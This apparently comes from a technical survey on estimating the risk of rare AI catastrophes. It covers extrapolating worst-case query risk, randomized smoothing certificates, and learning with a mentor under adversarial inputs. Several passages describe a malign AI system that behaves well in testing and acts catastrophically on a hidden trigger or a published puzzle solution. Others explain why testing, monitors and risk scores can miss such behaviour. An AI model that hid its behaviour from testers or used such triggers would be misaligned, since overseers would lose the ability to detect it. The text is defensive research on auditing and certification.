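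This makes it hard to infer the risk of one query from the risk of a similar one. For example, Plaut and colleagues' assumption of local generalization would hold only under a measure of similarity that places these rewordings far apart, even though they mean almost the same thing.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict the highest risk among up to 90,000 queries. Here a query's risk p is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful output in response.

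The method first converts each risk p to a score, −log(−log p), which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fits a straight line through the ten points, and extends the line to rarer queries.

Extreme value theory explains why we would expect a line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a high score s is 1 − exp(−e^(−(s−m)/b)) for some constants m and b. When s is large, this is close to e^(−(s−m)/b), whose logarithm, −(s − m)/b, is a straight line in s. Jones and colleagues give informal reasons for expecting the Gumbel case and otherwise rely on experiments.

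The table shows how the extrapolation works for a made-up line on which the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Risk p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A sample of 1,000 queries supports roughly the first two rows, and the forecast fills in the others.

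In the main experiments, the forecasts missed the true worst risk by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts' average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

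Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of about 3.5 orders of magnitude or more. The method therefore seems fairly accurate most of the time but very inaccurate otherwise, which is a problem when the purpose is to rule out disasters.

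The forecast also applies only to a selector that draws n queries independently from the tested distribution and keeps the worst. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their queries in response to the model's answers, or deployments whose queries come from a different distribution.

A test set can miss the dangerous queries even when it is drawn from the same distribution as deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual type with a risk of 50%. A test set of 1,000 contains no such query about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 90,000 contains nine on average. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted through them gives no information about the risk of the unusual type.

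Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found errors in this direction on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a worst-case risk 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

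They also ran a test that included a selector. The model had to keep a password secret, and an optimizer had tuned 0.32% of the inputs against that model. A sample of 44 inputs usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In a related theorem, Schwarzer and Niekum show that however small the KL divergence between two distributions, their worst risks can differ by an arbitrarily large amount once the deployment is big enough. For the same reason, a selector with a small KL divergence from a safe base model can cause frequent catastrophes.

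They fine-tuned the models, rather than changing the forecast, so that the line fitted to a small sample would correctly predict the worst cases in a larger one. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password test and by a factor of 14 for an agent avoiding traps on a grid, and it also lowered the worst risks. But the training needs examples of the relevant inputs, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack that nobody has sampled yet. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to score well without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for one form of this, leaks that come after the part of a reply that the score covers, and found none in 8,064 replies.

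### Estimating a risk without finding an example

All of these methods start from tested states. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic failures too rare for any tester to produce. Even a malign AI system that tries to behave well in testing will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it does so once in a trillion inputs, a billion tests have only a 0.1% chance of exposing it, but a calculation from the system's internal structure might show that the probability isn't zero.

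The calculation could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still distinguish a benign system from a malign one. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system should almost never take one by accident, while a malign system takes one deliberately under some conditions.

The centre gives an example in which a detector flags an action only if the action is extreme in 20 ways at once. Testers may never see all 20 together, but they can study each separately. If each occurs with probability 1/100 and they are independent, the combination has probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single hidden trigger switches on all 20, they are not independent, and the true probability could be as high as 1/100.

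One proposed method estimates the probability that a neural network's output is catastrophic without anyone choosing a particular input. The network transforms its input in a series of layers. The tester starts with a distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of values it produces in the first layer, for example by a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations. The tester then repeats this for each later layer and calculates the probability of catastrophe from the approximate distribution of final outputs.

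The researchers point out a basic flaw in this method. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the second computes h(x) again and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but if the approximation doesn't preserve how the first result depends on x, it models the two as independent coin flips and gives a 50% chance of agreement. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong for a network that does related calculations in several layers. When the centre published the proposal, it also reported that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling in experiments.

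Even a perfect calculation gives the risk under only one distribution of inputs. If a system causes a catastrophe when it receives the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, and that solution is a string of 128 random bits, the risk under a uniform distribution over such strings is only about 3 in 10³⁹. This estimate is correct and looks reassuring, but the system will cause a catastrophe as soon as somebody publishes the solution.

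### Failures that exist but are too hard to find

Anyone who knows the 128-bit string can reach the catastrophic state with certainty, even though an outsider has almost no chance of guessing it. Someone who tries a trillion strings has a chance of about 3 in 10²⁷ of hitting the right one, and finding it by trial and error would take a trillion computers the age of the universe. Much of cryptography relies on secrets being this hard to guess, and it is sound to ignore the catastrophic state if only outsiders might try to reach it.

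The Alignment Research Center discusses a version based on satisfiability problems. A formula contains variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". An assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. An AI system could act catastrophically whenever its input is a satisfying assignment for a particular formula F. The system can easily check an assignment by going through the clauses. But researchers know of no efficient method for finding a satisfying assignment in every case, and most believe none exists.

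An auditor who can't solve F might estimate the risk instead. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. Treating m such clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)ᵐ that a random assignment satisfies them all. For a randomly written formula, this is exactly the right average. With 300 variables and 1,800 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

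2³⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴,

so the auditor would conclude that F almost certainly has none.

Now suppose that whoever wrote F first chose a secret assignment and then kept only random clauses that it satisfies. F then has at least one satisfying assignment, which its author knows. The auditor's calculation was correct for random formulas, so it doesn't apply to F. In this simple construction, the secret assignment rules out one of the eight combinations of signs for each clause, so each term is true under that assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. The auditor could detect this bias, and perhaps recover much of the secret, by counting how often each variable appears with and without "not", though a more careful author could hide the assignment better.

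Computational hardness therefore protects only against selectors that don't have a solution to F. The AI system may be no better at solving F than the auditor is, but it only has to recognise a solution it is given. That solution can come from the formula's author, a lucky user, or people who spend years on the puzzle and then publish the answer. Hardness also gives no protection against a state that arises for reasons unrelated to any search.

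A result about the hardest cases also may not apply to the case at hand. Ford and colleagues note that calculating a classifier's exact distance to its nearest error is a computationally hard problem of the same general kind. Gradient search still finds errors close to most images, because an attacker doesn't need the nearest one.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence too. Several published defences for image classifiers had appeared to work because they flattened the slopes that gradient search follows, so the search stopped finding errors. Ford and colleagues tested these defences in random noise and found that the error rate had not improved. When that rate hasn't fallen, the isoperimetric inequality still guarantees that half of all noisy images lie within the same distance of an error as before. Other researchers had already found the errors with different kinds of search.

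The Alignment Research Center accepts that it cannot get accurate estimates for every possible system. Its more modest hope relies on the fact that some process selected the dangerous system. If training produced a formula with a hidden solution, then training used information that distinguishes this formula from a random one, and did so within the developers' resources. The auditors would start from an estimate that treats the system as random, then update it alongside training, using everything that training uses. This requires access to the whole training process, since the finished formula alone may look random to them.

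## Noise added after the adversary has moved

Gradient search finds errors close to most images because the attacker knows exactly what the classifier will process. A defender can remove that knowledge by adding fresh noise to each image after it arrives. The attacker must then choose the image before the noise is added, which favours the defender. Randomized smoothing uses this order of moves to guarantee a classifier's answer against every small change to an image, even if the adversary knows the classifier perfectly.

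### A vote that small changes can't overturn

Any classifier f, such as a neural network that assigns photographs to classes, has a smoothed version g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value in each copy, and returns the class that f gives most often. With infinitely many copies, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return under this noise.

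Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an adversary can move x without changing this vote. Suppose f gives the most common class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every image whose distance from x is less than

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

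Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining 1 − p_A, the certified distance is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For example, if f gives 99% of noisy copies the same class, the vote can't change within 2.33σ. The theorem assumes nothing about how f works or was trained.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what we know. Call the winning class A, and let the adversary shift the image from x to x + δ. A particular noisy image y has one probability density if the noise started from x and another if it started from x + δ. The second density divided by the first is

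exp([2δ·(y − x) − ‖δ‖²] / 2σ²),

which depends only on how far y lies from x in the direction of the shift. The worst classifier must answer A on a set of images with total probability p_A before the shift, and that set should have as little probability as possible afterwards. It therefore consists of the images with the smallest ratios, which lie furthest back, away from the direction of the shift. If it included an image further forward instead, swapping that image for equally probable ones further back would make A rarer after the shift.

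So the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the problem reduces to the robot at a straight cliff. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. A shift of length r brings the image that much closer, so the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Nobody can certify a larger distance from the vote shares alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary has exactly these shares at x and changes its vote just beyond the certified distance.

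### What the certificates cost and how much they cover

For a large network, p_A is too hard to compute exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely winning class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit for that class's probability with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula. Otherwise, the procedure returns no answer. The second step uses new copies because the class that won the first count may have led partly by chance.

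Sampling also limits the certified distance. Even if all n copies agree, the best lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), which gives a distance of 3.20σ for 10,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000.

Wider noise increases the certified distance for a given vote share but makes images harder to recognise. At a noise width of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a noisy colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is typically about 97 units from the original. The researchers therefore trained f on noisy images and obtained these results on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes.

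| Noise width used | Correct, no attack | Certified distance | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. Within months, Salman, Yang and colleagues (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, 2019) raised the 49% to 56% by training f on images altered to mislead the smoothed classifier. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, 2021) combined three to ten networks to form f, which increased the average certified distance by 5% to 21%.

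Recent work has extended the method and tried to speed it up. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to maps that show which pixels influenced a classifier's answer, and certifies them pixel by pixel. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network as linear around each image, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. It describes its certificates as statistically sound, but they seem to depend on the linear approximation, which the 2019 theorem does not require.

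*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method without random sampling, criticizes smoothing for sometimes certifying an image wrongly. The error rate is typically below 0.1%, but the paper argues that even this is unacceptable where security requires absolute guarantees. The risk grows if an attacker can rerun certification on the same bad image. With a 0.1% chance of error each time, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one false certificate.

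The remedy is a stricter confidence level. *LipNeXt* argues that this takes many more noisy copies, on top of the thousands or tens of thousands that each image already needs. But when all copies agree, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies to certify the same distance. Cohen and colleagues also found that their certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level. The computation needed for sampling seems a stronger objection than the remaining 0.1% chance of error.

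### Catastrophe risk after a displacement

Applied to the catastrophe indicator, the same argument gives the tighter of the two bounds that the robot near the cliff could use. If the smoothed risk at x is p, an adversary who moves the state by r before the noise falls can raise the risk to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Salman and colleagues prove this for any function with values between 0 and 1, so it also covers states in which catastrophe is likely but not certain. For a starting risk of one in a million, the table compares this formula with the plain slope bound, which adds 0.4 for each noise width moved.

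| Distance moved | Highest risk by the formula | Highest risk by the plain slope bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 1.6 in a million | 4% |
| 1σ | 9 in 100,000 | 40% |
| 2σ | 0.3% | 80% |
| 3σ | 4% | no limit |
| 5σ | 60% | no limit |

The slope bound is so much weaker because it assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere. Salman and colleagues show that where the risk is p, the slope can't exceed the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. For a risk of one in a million, this limit is about 0.000005/σ, roughly 80,000 times smaller than the slope at a cliff edge, so the adversary must move a long way before the risk can rise steeply.

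The risk for a robot near a straight edge can equal the formula's limit. With a noise width of 10 centimetres, a robot 47.5 centimetres from the edge has a one-in-a-million risk of falling. If an adversary moves it 30 centimetres closer, to 17.5 centimetres, the risk rises to 4%.

Starting from a lower risk helps only moderately. If the risk starts at one in a billion, a move of 5σ can still raise it to 16%. The formula gives the most risk an adversary can cause by moving before the noise is added. By the isoperimetric inequality, an adversary who moves afterward can cause at least that much.

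### When the formula applies

The formula requires normally distributed noise. Suppose instead that the robot's slips are equally likely to be any distance up to 10 centimetres either way. At 10 centimetres from the edge its risk is zero, and the formula would keep it at zero after any move. But after a move one centimetre closer to the edge, the robot falls 5% of the time. Real slips might follow the bell curve closely in the middle and still depart from it at 4.75 noise widths, a distance that normally distributed slips exceed about one time in a million. Engineers would need an enormous number of measurements to notice the difference.

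Software that generates its own noise controls the distribution better, unless somebody tampers with the generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that altering one bit in every 64 in a common random number generator could misstate a classifier's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

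The noise must also have the same width everywhere. Suppose the robot stands 47.5 centimetres from the edge on dry floor, where the noise width is 10 centimetres, and an adversary moves it one centimetre sideways onto ice, where the width is 20. The robot is no closer to the edge, but its risk jumps from one in a million to 0.9%. The formula's bound for a one-centimetre move is only 1.6 in a million. Even on a uniform floor, the wheels must slip equally in all directions. If they slip only parallel to the edge, the risk at each aim point is again 0 or 1.

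As before, the adversary may know everything about the system except the coming draw.

Something must also limit how far the adversary can move the state. A wall or a weak motor may do this for a robot, but anyone can send a classifier an entirely different image. The certificate is still useful then, even though the classifier receives only the altered image. If the classifier certifies a distance of 0.5 around that image, and the attacker changed the original by less than 0.5, the original would have received the same answer.

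The usefulness of such a limit depends on how distance is measured. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by one step out of 255 moves the image by about 1.5, although nobody would see the difference. The 49% result at distance 0.5 does not cover this change, even if most votes would survive it. The mismatch may be even larger for language models, because a rewording that barely changes a query's meaning can change the risk by orders of magnitude.

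Mismatched measures can also mislead people who test certificates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses votes over 20 noisy copies of each input to defend a system that detects computer network break-ins. In every comparison, the share of inputs that survived an attack exceeded the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper takes this as a sign that the certificates are conservative.

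The comparison is hard to interpret, however. The attacks limited the change to each feature, while the certificates limit the total straight-line distance. The survival rate also counts only inputs that the system had classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all inputs. The attackers also designed their changes against a different model, and an attack aimed directly at the smoothed system might have succeeded more often.

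### A vote can use thousands of draws, but a fall takes only one

The certificate for an image covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not the classifier's answer on any single copy. If the classifier labels 99% of the copies correctly, it gets one in a hundred wrong before an adversary changes the image. If an adversary then moves the image by almost the certified distance of 2.33σ, the classifier may get nearly half of the copies wrong, but the vote will still be right.

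This difference matters more than any of the formula's conditions when the outcome is a physical catastrophe. A robot can photograph the ground, classify a thousand noisy copies of the picture, and take a majority vote to decide where the edge is. But when it moves, its wheels slip only once, and that slip determines where it ends up.

If a robot has a one-in-a-million risk of falling and an adversary moves it 4σ towards a straight edge, the risk rises to 23%. If the outcome instead depended on a majority vote of 1,001 independent slips, the chance of a fall would be less than one in 10⁷⁰, and the vote would remain safe until the adversary had moved the robot 4.75σ. But only one slip actually happens, and to keep its risk to at most 0.1%, the designers must limit the adversary's move to 1.66σ.

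Establishing the initial risk is also harder for physical systems. To show with 99.9% confidence that a risk is at most one in a million, testers need about 6.9 million draws without a catastrophe. A classifier can process that many noisy images in a computer, but a robot's designers need a simulator or a reliable model of the noise.

Smoothing is therefore best suited to decisions that a system can compute repeatedly before it acts. For example, a monitor might vote on whether a proposed action is dangerous and block the action if the vote goes against it. But the certificate guarantees only that the vote is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) found large regions in which a network misclassifies every image, and these regions were more effective against smoothed classifiers than the individual errors used to construct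 them. The paper measured the strength of an attack by the certified distance around the wrong answer.

Votes over a limited number of copies are also partly random, which an attacker can exploit by trying repeatedly. If a classifier answers correctly with probability p and uses new noise each time, it answers correctly on all N attempts with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.999 and a thousand attempts, that is about 37%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small photographs with votes over up to 100 copies. Accuracy fell at every vote size tested as the attacker resubmitted the same image.

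They recommend using the same noise patterns every time, so that resubmitting an image gains nothing. Reusing patterns could let the attacker foresee the noise, but with enough copies, a fixed collection gives nearly the same vote as a fresh one. Lucas and colleagues attacked both versions with gradient search and found them about equally robust with around five or more copies. This experiment tested only one kind of attack, and the sampled certificates still assume that the noise is independent of the image.

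Using the same noise in every run would be a mistake when only one draw counts, because an adversary who had watched one run would know the noise in every later run. Even with fresh noise for each attempt, the risk of 9 in 100,000 after a move of one noise width adds up to a 58% chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 attempts.

### An adversary that reacts to earlier noise

When an agent acts over many steps, the adversary can see how earlier noise turned out, perhaps from the agent's actions, and choose its next move accordingly. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) studies this case. At each step, the adversary alters what the agent observes, and the agent then adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the observation before choosing an action. The agent draws the noise once per step instead of taking a vote over several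 draws.

The adversary has a single budget B for the whole episode. If its changes have lengths e₁, e₂, …, √(e₁² + e₂² + …) must not exceed B. It can spread this budget evenly or save it for important moments, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in a video game.

If the adversary had to fix all its changes in advance, one could join the observations into one long list of numbers and apply the one-step theorem. The attack would shift the noisy list's bell-shaped distribution without changing its shape. But an adversary that reacts to the noise might alter the second observation only when the first draw of noise had left the agent in a weak position. The size of the second shift then depends on the first draw, so the attacked distribution is no longer a shifted copy of the original. The proof that the worst case has a flat boundary fails because it relies on such a copy.

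Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by showing that an adversary can't raise the worst-case limit by reacting to earlier noise. Randomizing its choices doesn't help either, because for every history some single choice does at least as well as a random mixture. The adversary also loses nothing by using its whole budget.

Once the adversary has chosen the second-to-last change, the remaining budget fixes the length of the last one, so the noise added between them can influence only the last change's direction. Normal noise is the same in every direction, so this direction doesn't affect the worst case. One earlier change can therefore replace both. For example, a single change of length σ replaces changes of 0.6σ and 0.8σ, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Repeating this argument back to the start leaves one change of length B, made before any noise is added, which the one-step theorem covers.

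If an episode ends in catastrophe with probability p when nobody interferes, the adversary can therefore raise this to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ).

A reactive adversary may do better than a non-reactive one in a particular game, but neither can exceed this limit. An attack may also change some actions during the episode. Earlier methods certified the action at each step and lost their guarantee for the episode if a single step failed.

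The paper is about altered observations, but its proof doesn't require them. It requires each new state to depend on the adversary's change and the noise only through their sum. A robot that someone pushes before each independent slip fits, as long as the slips have a constant width and the pushes stay within the budget.

Long episodes weaken the guarantee because both the risk and the adversary's changes accumulate. A risk of one in a million per step becomes 0.1% over 1,000 steps, and an adversary with a total budget of σ can raise that to at most 1.8%. If the adversary can instead make a change of 0.1σ at every step, its total budget is 0.1σ × √1,000, or 3.2σ, and the limit rises to 53%.

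Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two video games and two simple control tasks. In a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, and in balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed agents were guaranteed to perform better under any attack within the budget than ordinary agents actually performed under one practical attack. For a full game of Pong, they report that the guarantees do not scale with the length of the game.

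Their estimates used 10,000 simulated episodes, which is enough to estimate an average score but too few to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Even if none of the episodes ends in catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as about 0.03% at 95% confidence. An adversary with a budget of σ could raise that risk to about 0.75%.

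## Learning with a mentor when inputs are random, constrained or adversarial

A smoothing certificate starts from an already measured vote or risk. An agent in a new environment has no such measurement, and it can't find out how dangerous an action is by trying it. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, provided that the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks over time. Whether the agent stays safe when an adversary picks its inputs depends on how abruptly risk changes between inputs, how precisely the adversary can target particular inputs, and how complex the mentor's behaviour is.

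### Payoffs that multiply

In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input x, which serves as the state. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and follows the answer. The payoff v(x, y) of action y is the probability that no catastrophe occurs in that round, given that none has occurred before. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, whether or not the risks are independent.

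The agent's regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's, on the same inputs. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent survives with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02. As the number of rounds T grows, both the agent's total regret and the fraction of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question should approach 0. The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is, since an agent that perfectly matches a reckless mentor can still suffer a catastrophe.

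Ordinary online learning adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, and theorists are satisfied if the average regret per round goes to 0. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does well by that standard. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 0.004% chance of avoiding one.

The agent never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. The positive results therefore hold for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions, even one that an adversary picks after watching the whole run.

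### Local generalization

Write m(x) for the mentor's action at input x. Local generalization requires a constant L such that

|v(x, m(x)) − v(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′.

Both payoffs are for input x. The first comes from the mentor's action at x, and the second from the action the mentor would take at x′. So an agent that copies the mentor's action from a nearby input adds at most L times the distance between the two inputs to its risk.

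Local generalization is a strict condition where the mentor switches actions. Suppose a robot is driving towards a cliff and the mentor stops it 30 centimetres before the edge. The condition requires that one centimetre past that point, driving on is only slightly more dangerous than stopping, because the mentor would have driven on a centimetre earlier. It therefore rules out any switch at which the wrong action is suddenly fatal.

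Local generalization holds with constant 2L if every action's payoff has Lipschitz constant L and the mentor always takes the safest action. At x′, the mentor's action for x′ is at least as safe as its action for x. Moving from x′ to x changes each action's payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. At x, the mentor's action for x′ can therefore be worse than its action for x by at most 2L times that distance.

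Wheel slip of constant width satisfies this condition. With a noise width of 10 centimetres, the risk changes by at most 4 per metre, as in the robot example. The payoff is 1 minus a smoothed risk, and the slip occurs at random after the adversary has picked the input and the agent has picked the action. If the adversary saw each slip in advance, or if the average were only over our uncertainty about where the edge is, the adversary would be choosing between payoffs of 0 and 1, and no L would exist.

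Plaut and colleagues (2025) consider this difficulty for X-rays. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they suggest using a better description of the images that places the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to be able to tell how far the present input is from the inputs it has asked about. It doesn't need to know this description or the value of L.

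This reply seems to move the problem more than solve it. A distance measure that separates inputs wherever the risk jumps already contains much of the information about where the catastrophe set begins. The paper acknowledges that its algorithm relies on computing these distances perfectly. That amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

### How precisely the adversary can aim

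Inputs might come at random from the base distribution, or an adversary might choose each one freely. A constrained adversary falls between these extremes. For each input, it sees everything that has happened so far and picks a distribution whose density ratio to the base distribution is at most κ. The input is then drawn at random from that distribution.

Which mentors an agent can learn to copy depends on how freely the inputs can be chosen. In the simplest case, inputs are points on a line, and the mentor takes one action to the left of a threshold and another from the threshold onwards. The agent knows that the mentor's policy has this form but not where the threshold is.

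The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. For thresholds it is 1, because a single input can lie on either side of the threshold, but no threshold gives "right" for the left-hand of two inputs and "left" for the right-hand one. For intervals, where the mentor takes the unusual action only between two edges, it is 2.

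The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes a free adversary can force. The adversary shows an input, the learner predicts the mentor's action, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong, as long as some policy in the class agrees with everything declared so far. The dimension is infinite for thresholds, because the adversary can keep bisecting the interval that may still contain the cut-off, as in the earlier example. If the cut-off had only a million possible positions, bisection would force at most 19 mistakes.

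An adversary with finite κ soon can't aim precisely enough to keep this up, but a general result is hard to prove when the adversary reacts to earlier draws, because proofs that rely on independence then fail. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and κ = 10. The first input is 0.62, and the adversary then draws every later input from between 0.57 and 0.67. Averaged over the first draw, each later input is spread over almost the whole interval, yet they all fall in the same tenth of it. Only about a tenth of independent inputs with the same spread would fall there.

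*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) solves this problem with a coupling, which is a way of generating two random processes together so that they can be compared. Suppose the adversary names a set S with at least 1/κ of the base probability, and the input is drawn from the base distribution restricted to S. We can generate the same input by making k draws from the base distribution and choosing at random among those that land in S. If none does, which happens with probability at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵏ, we draw from S directly. Every distribution with density ratio at most κ is a mixture of such restricted distributions, so the argument covers them all.

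The k draws don't depend on S, so they remain independent from round to round however the adversary reacts. If k is somewhat larger than κ log T, all T inputs are almost certainly among the kT random draws. For a million rounds and κ = 10, 175 draws per round keep the chance of any exception below 1%. The adversary is then no more powerful than someone who picks one of 175 random inputs each round. This is nearly a converse of the best-of-N bound, under which picking one of N draws gives a density ratio of at most N.

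The coupling limits how tightly a reactive adversary can concentrate its inputs. An interval of width 0.0001 contains about 17,500 of the 175 million random draws, and even the fullest such interval contains only slightly more. So no interval that narrow can hold more than about 2% of the million inputs, even if we choose the interval after seeing them all.

For ordinary learning, this makes finite VC dimension sufficient. If d is the VC dimension, Haghtalab and colleagues show that an algorithm's total regret grows roughly as √(Td log(Tκ/d)), and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. When T is a million and d = 1, raising κ from 100 to a million increases this expression by only 22%, but its value is in the thousands in both cases. That is negligible as an average per round but would be useless as a limit on the number of catastrophes.

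### An agent that votes on actions and asks when inputs are unfamiliar

The algorithm in the 2024 paper combines two ideas. One keeps mistakes rare, and the other keeps each mistake cheap.

To make mistakes rare, the agent uses Hedge, a standard method for learning from a list of candidate policies. A class with finite VC dimension d may contain infinitely many policies, so the agent first replaces it with a finite list. For every policy in the class, the list contains one that differs from it on at most a fraction ε of the base distribution. The list needs at most (41/ε)ᵈ entries.

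All entries start with equal weight. In each round the agent proceeds as follows:

1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and follows the answer. It then slightly lowers the weight of every policy on the list that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has taken the same action at a stored input within distance ε^(1/n), where n is the number of coordinates of an input, the agent takes the proposed action.
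4. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.

The third step requires a stored answer with the same action, since the agent would learn little about swerving left from a nearby input at which the mentor swerved right. When the agent does act on its own, its action is one the mentor took at most ε^(1/n) away. By local generalization, the action adds at most Lε^(1/n) to the risk. The difference between two products of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most the sum of the shortfalls, so

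regret ≤ (number of mistakes) × Lε^(1/n).

The agent doesn't ask too many questions about unfamiliar inputs. Sometimes it asks when the proposed action was right but no stored answer was close enough to confirm it. Any two of these inputs with the same mentor action must be more than ε^(1/n) apart, and only about 1/ε points that far apart fit into a region of fixed size. When the proposed action was wrong, the question counts towards Hedge's mistakes, which are already limited.

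Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Written with the density ratio, their main bound on expected regret is

constant × d L κ T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T.

Putting this ε into their more general bound appears to give (log T)² instead of log T. Either way, the regret and the share of rounds with questions both go to 0. If the mentor's class has finite Littlestone dimension d, the same bound holds without κ, against an adversary that chooses every input freely.

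The next table shows the effect of the choice of ε over a million rounds. The last two rows use the explicit constants from the analysis of Hedge, with d = 1 and L = 1, and leave out mistakes caused by replacing the mentor's policy with a stand-in.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/(2n+1)) | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Distance within which an input is familiar | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Chance of a random question in each round | 10% | 72% |
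| Limit on the expected number of mistakes | 2,600 | 65 |
| Resulting limit on the added risk | 26% | no limit |

With one coordinate, the agent may make thousands of mistakes, but each adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. With ten coordinates, it makes fewer mistakes only because it asks the mentor in most rounds, and each mistake could add 27 percentage points. For n = 10, T^(−1/(2n+1)) falls to 0.01 only after 10⁴² rounds. If the logarithm is squared, the bound for n = 10 rises until T reaches about 10¹⁸.

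An adversary with more freedom to choose inputs adds mistakes where the mentor's policy and its stand-in differ. The mentor's policy is fixed before the first round, so only one stand-in matters, and the density-ratio bound limits the expected number of these mistakes to κεT. For n = 1 and a million rounds, this is 100κ. With κ = 100, the limit on all mistakes is about 12,600, which is too high to guarantee anything when L = 1.

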